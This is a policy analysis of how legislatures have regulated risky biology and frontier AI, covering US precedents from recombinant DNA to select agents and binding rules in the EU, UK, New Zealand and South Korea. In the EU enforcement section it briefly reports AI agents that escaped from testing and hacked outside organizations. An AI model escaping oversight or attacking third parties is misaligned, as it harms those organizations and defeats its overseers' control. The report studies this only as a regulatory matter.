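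The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this agreement in June 1976. NIH had no statutory power to regulate anyone, as *Asilomar Case Summary* points out, so it could bind only its own staff and the scientists it funded. Other federal research agencies adopted the guidelines, but private companies remained free to ignore them. The federal policies of 2026 on risky research and DNA orders have much the same gap.

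A committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could cover all recombinant DNA research. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, counts 12 bills on the subject in the Congress of 1977–78. He recalls that legislators' enthusiasm cooled as scientists organized against the bills.

Many researchers at first asked for a federal law because Cambridge, Massachusetts, and other towns had begun to write their own rules, but they objected to the one Senator Edward Kennedy proposed. His bill would have created an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of non-biologists, to set safety standards and license laboratories, according to Fields in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist, helped unite more than two dozen scientific groups behind a milder set of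 principles. In July 1977, *Science* published a resolution signed by 173 participants at a research conference who opposed restrictive legislation, according to Peterson (2010) in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*.

New evidence helped the scientists' case. A June 1977 workshop concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most of this work could not start an epidemic, even with foreign DNA inside it. The benefits also became easier to see. Scientists had used the technique to make human insulin by 1978, and Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017) suggest in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* that its promise may have outweighed legislators' ethical concerns.

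Kennedy put off action in September 1977. In the House, the main dispute was over whether federal law should override local rules. Harvard lobbied hard for the override, and a congressional aide called one version of the legislation "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win*. Environmental groups opposed the override. The legislation died in a House committee, partly because the committee's chair and the chair of the subcommittee drafting the bill disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

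The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research were hard to update even though they were not a law, which complicates the usual lesson that Congress was wise not to write early fears into law. Fredrickson writes that the guidelines needed revision within six months, but NIH had set out no procedure for revising them, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Environmental reviews, lawsuits and public hearings all slowed the work. The version that took effect in January 1979 included a process for continual change, and by 1980 most experiments needed only minimal containment.

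LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who later served on NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the lack of a clear revision process may have done more harm than the strictness of the original rules. Choosing guidance over a statute therefore does not guarantee that officials will keep the guidance current. The 2010 guidance on DNA screening is another example, since federal officials took 13 years to replace it.

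### Select agent rules before and after the anthrax letters

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection. He used a forged letterhead to pass off a private home as a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious when Harris called to complain about the delay, and police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited a private person from acquiring plague, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

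A federal committee proposed a solution, and Congress included it in an antiterrorism act that President Clinton signed in April 1996. The act created the select agent list and required laboratories to register before they sent or received anything on it. This covered transfers like the one in the Harris case, but a laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped it did not have to register.

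That omission mattered in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters. Morse explains that the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it included only laboratories that had transferred the bacterium since April 1997.

Congress then moved very fast. Brickley's *New Antiterrorism Tenets Trouble Scientists* says the USA PATRIOT Act "whipped through Congress"; it became law on 26 October 2001. The act barred certain people from possessing select agents and made it a crime to hold any biological agent without a peaceful purpose. In June 2002, a second law extended registration to the possession and use of select agents, and created today's background checks and inspections.

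The Federal Select Agent Program (2023) reports no confirmed theft from a registered laboratory since 2003. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the rules prevented an attack, since nobody knows how many thefts would have occurred without them. Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters concluded that the spores had presumably come from a federal laboratory. Registration might have helped them find the source sooner, but it would not necessarily have stopped an authorized insider.

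The 2002 law has adapted better than its hurried passage might suggest, because Congress left the list of regulated agents and most of the security rules to agencies. The agencies added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the most dangerous agents, partly to address the insider threat, and the agencies could make the change without new legislation. The process can still be slow, however, and the agencies did not add the SARS virus until 2013, a decade after the epidemic.

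### A smallpox crime and a chemical security program

Congress acted on smallpox before anyone had misused synthetic DNA to make it. In December 2004, a short section of a large intelligence reform act made it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesize the smallpox virus without government authorization. The minimum sentence was 25 years. Building the virus from synthetic DNA was very difficult at the time, but legislators expected it to become easier.

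Congress defined the prohibited virus to include smallpox and any "derivative" of its more lethal form that contains more than 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence. As Epstein and colleagues explain, this arguably includes vaccinia, a related virus used in the smallpox vaccine. A defendant could reply that vaccinia is a separate virus, not a derivative, but a DNA supplier would not want to risk 25 years in prison on that argument. In 2006, the federal biosecurity advisory board recommended repealing the provision.

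An agency could have corrected a technical definition in a regulation after a comment period. Because Congress put this definition in a criminal statute, only Congress could rewrite it. The law shows that legislators can act before a disaster, but that they still need expert advice on the wording when they do.

Chemical plant security is the opposite case, because the rules were flexible but did not last. The attacks of September 2001 raised fears that terrorists might steal or release toxic chemicals. Congress took five years to agree on a response, a brief provision in a 2006 spending act. The Department of Homeland Security identified high-risk plants and set performance standards for their security. It could require a plant to control access, for example, but could not insist on a particular fence or camera, so companies could adopt new equipment without waiting for new rules.

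Congress first authorized the program for only three years and then renewed it repeatedly. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for another extension. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected when colleagues asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. The extension then needed scarce floor time, and the program's authority ran out on 28 July. Companies could keep their precautions, but the department could no longer inspect about 3,200 high-risk sites, enforce their security plans or check their workers against the terrorist watchlist.

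### Why Congress acts in bursts

The time from a warning to a federal law varied enormously.

| Event | Legal response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' call for a pause on some recombinant DNA work, 1974 | NIH guidelines, but no statute | About two years for the guidelines |
| Mail-order plague, May 1995 | Registration of select agent transfers | 11 months |
| Anthrax letters, September 2001 | Limits on who may possess select agents | Five weeks |
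| Anthrax letters, September 2001 | Registration of possession, with inspections | Nine months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Security rules for chemical plants | Five years |

In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon developed an account of such timing based on three "streams" that usually run separately. In the problem stream, an event or a statistic persuades officials that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes elections, public mood and the balance of power in Congress. When all three come together, a policy window opens, and someone has to push a prepared solution through before attention moves elsewhere.

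The select agent laws fit this account well. The anthrax letters gave Congress an urgent problem, and few members wanted to appear weak on terrorism. The existing registration program supplied most of a solution. In 1977, by contrast, the problem seemed less serious as evidence of safety accumulated, and scientists and environmental groups disagreed about the solution.

In September 2026, senators working on AI safety bills had identified a problem and had growing political support, but they had not agreed on a solution. By contrast, specialists have refined proposals for DNA screening for 20 years, but no attack with synthetic DNA has forced Congress to choose among them.

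Mehta and Hopkins use Kingdon's account to argue that a window for DNA screening is open now. They count three federal actions on the subject between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Most of these actions are reports, letters, executive documents and bills, and none is a federal statute requiring sellers to screen. The count shows that attention has grown, but not that a law is close. A general weakness of Kingdon's theory is that a window is much easier to identify after a law has passed than to predict.

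The theory implies that members who wait for a crisis before drafting a bill will probably have only a few weeks to write it. They are then likely to fix only the weakness the last attacker exploited, as Congress did in 1996 when it regulated shipments of pathogens but not stocks. Drafting a careful bill in advance is therefore useful even if the current Congress will not pass it.

### The limits of four precedents

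These four cases are not a fair sample of how Congress handles technology. Writers on biosecurity remember them because something dramatic happened, such as an attack, a scientific revolt or the collapse of a program. They write less about cases in which Congress waited and the danger disappeared, or about routine statutes that worked. Three of the four also led to laws shaped by fear of terrorism after 2001, when security bills were unusually easy to pass.

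Another case, taken alone, might suggest that Congress regulates biology too quickly. In December 2015, Congress used a spending act to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit the heritable DNA of human embryos. Scientists had published the first experiments on editing embryos with the gene-editing tool CRISPR that same year. Spivak and colleagues object that Congress cut short a national debate and obstructed work on preventing some inherited diseases.

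The precedents can therefore show that particular failures are possible, but not how often they occur. They also concern laboratories, organisms and factories, which inspectors can examine. Copies of an open-weight model can spread around the world within hours, so a late AI law may be harder to enforce than a late anthrax law.

### Leaving the details to an agency

The most common way to keep a statute current is for Congress to set the duty and an agency to fill in the details. In 1978 House staff drafted a simple bill of this kind for recombinant DNA. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo explaining the bill, Zimmerman blames the failure of earlier bills partly on their administrative detail, which gave members many points to argue over. The 1978 bill would have applied NIH's safety standards to everyone for two years and let the health secretary revise them by regulation, as long as they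 still protected health and the environment.

Under the bill, the secretary would have needed to hold a public comment period before making a major revision, but could have exempted clearly safe work by issuing an order. Fredrickson endorsed the bill, but it never became law. An AI law could use the same approach to exempt harmless classes of biological models from testing requirements within weeks.

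Rulemaking adds its own delay, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its final decision, which can easily take more than a year. Companies may then sue. The agency also needs staff who understand the technology and leaders who want to use the power, and a president who dislikes the law can appoint people who neither understand the technology nor want to use the power.

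Courts have also made delegation riskier. For 40 years, under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still consider the agency's views.

Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to regulate "advanced AI models" without defining them, and the department included a small design tool trained on virus genomes. If the tool's developer had sued before 2024, the court would have asked whether the department's interpretation was reasonable. A court would now ask whether it was the best reading of the statute, so the department would be more likely to lose.

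Congress can reduce this risk by explicitly giving the agency discretion. A statute could cover "any model that the secretary determines could materially help a person make a biological weapon", and list the evidence the secretary must consider. The Court accepted that Congress may delegate in this way, within constitutional limits. Doing so is politically difficult because members have to vote openly to give an agency broad power, and such power was one of Cruz's objections to Warner's bill.

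### Performance standards in place of lists

Lists are easy to follow and enforce, but they go out of date. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI-designed sequences could quickly make the lists used to screen DNA orders outdated.

A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the method open. For example, a rule could require a supplier's system to detect 95 percent of the dangerous sequences in a secret test set, including sequences that AI has altered. The government could add harder examples to the test each year, and suppliers could improve their software without asking permission.

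Somebody first has to build a good test. Mehta and Hopkins caution that without validated measurements, a mandate could become a paperwork exercise with little security value. The same applies to tests of AI models. Small companies may also prefer a list because they can tell in advance whether they have complied. A sensible statute might require suppliers to follow the list as a minimum and also pass a test.

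### How a computing threshold goes out of date

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is easy to check, and developers know before they finish training whether a model will exceed it. But as training methods and data improve, developers need less computation to train an equally capable model.

If a given ability takes C operations today and the requirement halves every h months, then after t months it takes:

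operations needed = C × 2^(−t/h)

The table applies this to an ability that initially requires exactly 10²⁶ operations. The two halving times are illustrative, and progress in biology could be faster or slower.

| Time since the law took effect | If the requirement halves every 12 months | If it halves every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 × 10²⁵ | 10 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
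| 2 years | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 × 10²⁵ |

At the slower rate, a developer could reproduce the ability after three years with an eighth of the computing power. If the original training run cost $80 million, the new one would cost about $10 million at the same prices. The new model would be as dangerous as the one legislators had in mind, but neither law would cover it.

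The threshold can also become too broad. As companies buy more and faster chips, ordinary models may pass 10²⁶ operations without being near the frontier. The revenue test in both state laws limits this effect.

A law could let an agency revise its computing threshold, as SB 1047 would have done in California from 2027. SB 53 leaves that to the legislature. Regular revision would help for a few years. But if the agency kept halving the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability, the law would eventually cover many startups and university groups, most of whose models have little to do with biology.

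The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. Congress could require developers to run a short biological test on every model above it and impose expensive duties only for models that score high. It could also let the agency add a smaller model when there is specific evidence of risk. Developers would then be less certain whether the law applied to them, so the agency would need to publish its criteria and let them appeal.

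### Reviews and sunsets

Legislators can also require an agency to revisit its rules on a schedule. The select agent law requires a review of the list at least every two years, but the process can take much longer. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) removed five organisms, including three species of *Brucella* bacteria, after a biennial review. The rule has a docket number from 2019, and the change took effect in January 2025.

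The agency said it had started the review within two years of completing the previous one. A deadline for starting a review is evidently much weaker than one for finishing it. Congress could require a final decision by a fixed date and let affected companies or scientists sue if the agency missed it. That would pressure the agency, but it might also divert staff from inspections or encourage them to rush a technical judgment.

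A sunset clause puts the pressure on Congress instead, because the law expires unless members renew it. This can make a cautious legislator more willing to support a new rule, since a mistake will not last forever. The House's 1978 bill on recombinant DNA would have lasted two years, with that time used to collect evidence and set up a study commission. That was a sensible length, given how quickly scientists' view of the risk changed.

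The chemical security program shows the drawback of a sunset clause, which lets opponents end a law just by preventing a vote. A sunset clause can also discourage companies from investing in compliance when they expect the law to expire. Congress could get most of the benefit of a sunset clause by requiring hearings and an independent report after three years, while keeping the existing duties in force until it changed them.

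A sunset clause benefits different groups depending on which provision expires. If an AI law required federal testing and overrode state laws, Congress could set only the override to expire. States would regain their power if Congress did not renew it, so companies that wanted one national rule would have a reason to support renewal. If only the testing requirement expired and Congress did not act, neither federal testing rules nor state laws would apply.

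### Waiting or acting before a disaster

Recombinant DNA is the best precedent for waiting to legislate. The feared epidemics never came, and scientists learned within a few years that most of the work was safe. If Congress had written the 1976 precautions into a detailed statute, biologists might have spent far longer trying to get them removed.

But recombinant DNA research was regulated while Congress waited. Researchers had voluntarily paused the riskiest work, and NIH controlled most laboratories through federal funding. Officials later persuaded companies to follow NIH's guidelines too, partly by having the Food and Drug Administration require it for products that needed approval. Frontier AI developers do not depend on federal research grants, and no agency has to approve their models. Waiting to regulate AI therefore means relying on a few state transparency laws and the companies'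 own policies, which give the government much less control than NIH had in 1977.

The anthrax case favors acting earlier. Officials could have seen in 1996 that a register of shipments would miss existing stocks, and asking laboratories what they held would have taken little effort. Five people died before Congress closed the gap. A fuller register may well not have saved them, but it would have given investigators a better list on the first day.

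The strongest candidates for early legislation are duties that would still be useful if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected. One is keeping records of DNA orders, which would help officials investigate any suspicious outbreak. Another is testing the most capable models, because Congress could learn from a reassuring result that stricter rules were unnecessary. A permanent ban on a class of models is a poor candidate, since legislators could not easily learn whether the ban was a mistake.

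A crisis might lead Congress to pass a law faster than any of these arguments would, but the law could be a bad one, written in weeks by frightened members with little time for technical advice. Waiting for proof of harm is therefore risky for opponents of regulation too, because the rules Congress would accept after an attack are likely to be much stricter than those it could negotiate now.

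## What binding rules abroad have achieved

The European Union and South Korea passed binding laws on advanced AI without waiting for a disaster. The United Kingdom relies on agreements with companies, and New Zealand has tried to require DNA screening as part of a larger bill on gene technology. These choices give Congress only limited evidence of how rules work in practice, because South Korea's law took effect only in January 2026 and the EU could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until August.

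| Place | Measure | Binding? | Stage in December 2026 | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act duties for the most capable models | Yes | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Safety frameworks and formal requests for information |
| EU | Biotech Act, with DNA screening | Would be | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 | None yet |
| UK | DNA screening guidance | No | Published in October 2024 | Not measured |
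| UK | Testing by the AI Security Institute | No | Under way since 2023 | Some repairs to companies' safeguards |
| New Zealand | DNA screening in the Gene Technology Bill | Would be | Stalled | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes | In force since January 2026, with fines deferred | No clear evidence |

### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold and the same figure Anthropic proposed for a federal law. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's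 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents among the risks developers must address.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. But a tool trained only on virus genomes would normally be exempt, as it is in California, because it is not a general-purpose model.

The act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on systemic risk. A developer first writes a framework that sets out which levels of risk it would accept and what safeguards each level requires. Before release, it identifies the model's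 risks, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

In California, the hypothetical company whose chatbot helped beginners with laboratory work on a dangerous virus could publish a summary of that result and release the model, as long as it followed its own framework. Under the EU code, it would also have to judge the risk acceptable by criteria it had justified in advance, and report its assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office could then ask for the evidence or test the model itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, 3 percent would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

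Companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which is the weak point of the EU's Code of Practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts the requirement to set these criteria in advance as progress, because it makes a bad result harder to excuse afterwards. But a company could set a lenient standard, which would stand unless the AI Office challenged it.

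The code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. The European Commission (2025) gives signatories ten days to report a death once they know or reasonably suspect that their model was involved, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories would therefore have to report an attack with a pathogen, but a failed attempt would mostly appear as background in another report, since the code asks for data on near misses only in connection with a serious incident.

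*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed reported that Meta refused to sign any of it, complaining that the code was too restrictive, and that no Chinese company was on the list.

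### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers before the office, describes its approach until then as very cooperative.

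After the summer's break-ins, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall over particular incidents. In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from testing and hacked outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

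The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Bloomberg's report, as summarized in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). None of this concerns biological misuse, and the Commission has not announced a fine or restricted a model under these rules.

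The cases may depend on a gap in the act, which exempts research. Some lawyers argue that the escapes happened during internal testing and so fall outside the law. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say that an escape could still count as a failure to assess risk. The same dispute could arise in biology if a company discovered that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen, kept using it for its own research and guarded it badly. Signatories to the code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the act if a court reads the exemption broadly.

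The office is also short of people. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, answered a question from the European Parliament. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office part-time, but it is a poor substitute for staff who can test a model before its release.

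### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

American opponents of regulation can point out that the EU has already delayed part of its own law. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring tools, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies would need for compliance were not ready.

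The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the AI Office's power to enforce them. They also prohibited AI tools that make fake nude images of people, effective 2 December 2026. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Europe has abandoned rules on catastrophic risk. It strongly suggests that legislators should not set a deadline before the standards exist, including in any American law that depends on NIST to write tests.

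### Whether developers behaved differently

Companies sometimes keep products out of Europe. Apple, for example, has not launched its new Siri AI there, but that dispute is over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Virkkunen, Europe's tech chief, told Axios that nothing in the act prevented the launch and that it was Apple's "own decision" (*5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026). There is no comparable public evidence that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk have kept a frontier model off the European market. The Commission declined to tell reporters which versions of the models were available in the EU, which makes the question harder to settle.

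There is more evidence of changes in safety practice, though most of it concerns documents. OpenAI wrote a single framework to satisfy both SB 53 and EU law. *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers from the evaluation group METR, is based mainly on the EU code and secondarily on California's law. Georgetown University's CSET judged that the code went far beyond the industry's existing practice. But several signatories had safety policies before the code existed, and nobody has shown that the code has made their models harder to misuse for biology.

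Incident reporting may be the clearest change. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. SB 53 probably did not require a report because nobody was hurt. However, the AI Act's duties were already in force when the agents escaped and did not prevent the escapes. Companies may take the duties more seriously now that the office can impose fines.

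Economists have measured the GDPR's effect on investment, but not yet the act's. Doing so would be difficult after four months of enforcement, during a worldwide boom in AI spending. It is too early to claim either that the act has driven AI investment out of Europe or that it has done no harm.

### The proposed EU Biotech Act

The EU has no binding rule on DNA screening, but it may adopt one before the United States does. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen. Member states would enforce the law and audit suppliers, focusing on the riskiest ones. Mehta and Hopkins report that penalties could reach 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue and that adoption is expected in 2027. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must approve the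 text and could still change it.

For a large supplier, the proposed European penalty is much heavier than the one in S. 3741, the American screening bill. A company with $400 million in annual revenue could owe $20 million in Europe but at most $750,000 for a violation under the bill. The American maximum would be higher for suppliers with less than $15 million in revenue. Enforcement by 27 governments is a possible weakness. If one country audited carelessly, an attacker could look for a supplier there, unless the final law makes the national authorities apply the same tests.

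### Britain's voluntary approach

The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024. It advises suppliers to check sequences and customers, and to look harder at riskier orders, much as the American guidance of 2023 did. Britain did not tie the guidance to research funding, so a British university can buy from a supplier that ignores it. The United States now has the stronger rule on this point because of its new funding condition.

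Britain also tests AI models by agreement with their developers. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, examines models for dangerous abilities, including in biology. The EU code's drafters note with some envy that the institute has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it has no regulation to enforce. They credit higher pay, faster hiring and recruiters who travel to California.

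In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to repairs. This is more direct evidence of improved biological safeguards than anything yet available from the AI Act. It shows that skilled testers can achieve a good deal without legal powers when a company wants their help, but it is little guide to what they could achieve with an unwilling company, because the institute cannot demand access to a model or delay its release.

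Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. By the end of 2025 the government had not published a bill. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit, and Mehta and Hopkins think British policy has tended to follow American policy. If so, the lack of American action may have made it easier for the British government to wait.

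### A screening mandate inside New Zealand's gene bill

New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and would have a regulator set the procedures. The requirement is a small part of the bill, whose main purpose is to loosen the country's strict rules on genetically modified organisms. The bill has stalled over a long-running dispute about those rules among farmers, exporters and environmental groups.

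Someone who wants safer DNA sales may oppose modified crops, but cannot support one part of the bill without the other. American sponsors face a similar choice when they look for a larger bill to attach S. 3741 to. The annual defense bill could help it pass, but it could stall in a contested AI package that also overrides state laws.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and also places duties on developers. Developers whose systems exceed a computing threshold, set by the government at 10²⁶ operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The law covers safety in general and sets no specific test for biological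 weapons.

The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount is negligible for a frontier developer, though the law may still matter to companies that want good relations with the Korean government. The law shows that a country with its own AI industry can pass binding rules, but there is no clear evidence so far that it has changed a developer's biological safeguards, kept a model out of the country or moved investment.

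### How market access reaches foreign companies

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The EU can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU can't send police into the United States to enforce the Act, but it can threaten a company's European sales. A developer will usually comply if those sales are worth more than the cost of compliance. It may then use the same procedures everywhere, because it has little reason to run two sets of safety tests on one model.

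European rules work only on companies that want to sell in Europe, not on a Chinese developer that gives its model weights away. A large company can also comply in Europe alone. For example, it might delay a model there until it finishes the paperwork but release it immediately in the United States, where European law does not protect Americans.

DNA suppliers are easier for European law to reach. If the EU's Biotech Act passes, an American company that sells to a laboratory in Germany will have to screen that order and may find it simpler to screen all its orders. The Act would not affect American suppliers with no European customers, which are more worrying because they may be small and little known. It could therefore narrow the gap in screening of private American sales without closing it.

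Mehta and Hopkins argue that market size and informal contacts between officials help explain which countries act. New Zealand has a small market but close ties to officials in countries that were working on screening. China and India have large markets and weaker ties, and neither has a national screening policy.

### Where bills fail outside Congress

Other systems give opponents fewer chances to stop a bill once the government supports it. In Britain the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls its timetable, and the House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year. New Zealand and South Korea each have a single legislative chamber. In the EU, most laws need a majority in the Parliament and the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. One country usually cannot block such a law in the way that one senator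 stopped Warner's bill.

Countries with fewer obstacles to passing laws have not always passed more of them, because the decisive choice comes before a vote. British ministers can prevent an AI bill by not introducing one, and outsiders have no good way to force a vote. A governing coalition in New Zealand can leave a bill waiting when its members disagree. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so disagreements happen in public, and the long list of failed American proposals partly reflects how easy they are to introduce.

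### What could transfer to the United States

The EU's experience most strongly supports giving regulators a legal right to information. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both say they favor regulation, gave the AI Office less information than it wanted until it made formal requests. Congress could create such a right without first deciding whether the government may block a model.

Congress would also have more leverage than the EU, because a company can leave the European market and keep most of its business, but OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly leave the United States. Since both already write risk assessments for the AI Office, a federal law could accept the same documents and add little to their costs. That weakens the claim that a disclosure requirement would burden them, though concerns about delays and smaller developers remain.

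American drafters who copy the European text would need to state whether their law covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU is now arguing about after passing its own law. They would also need to fund testers before the law's duties begin. Britain's institute is the better example for this, and Congress could copy its hiring methods whether or not it passes a binding law.

The EU's heavy fines may be harder to adopt in the United States. The European Commission can routinely propose penalties based on global revenue, while a similar clause in an American bill would give opponents another reason to filibuster. For DNA screening, the size of a fine matters less than which sales it covers. The penalties in S. 3741 are modest, but they would apply to private sales, which the American funding condition leaves out and the British guidance covers only as advice.
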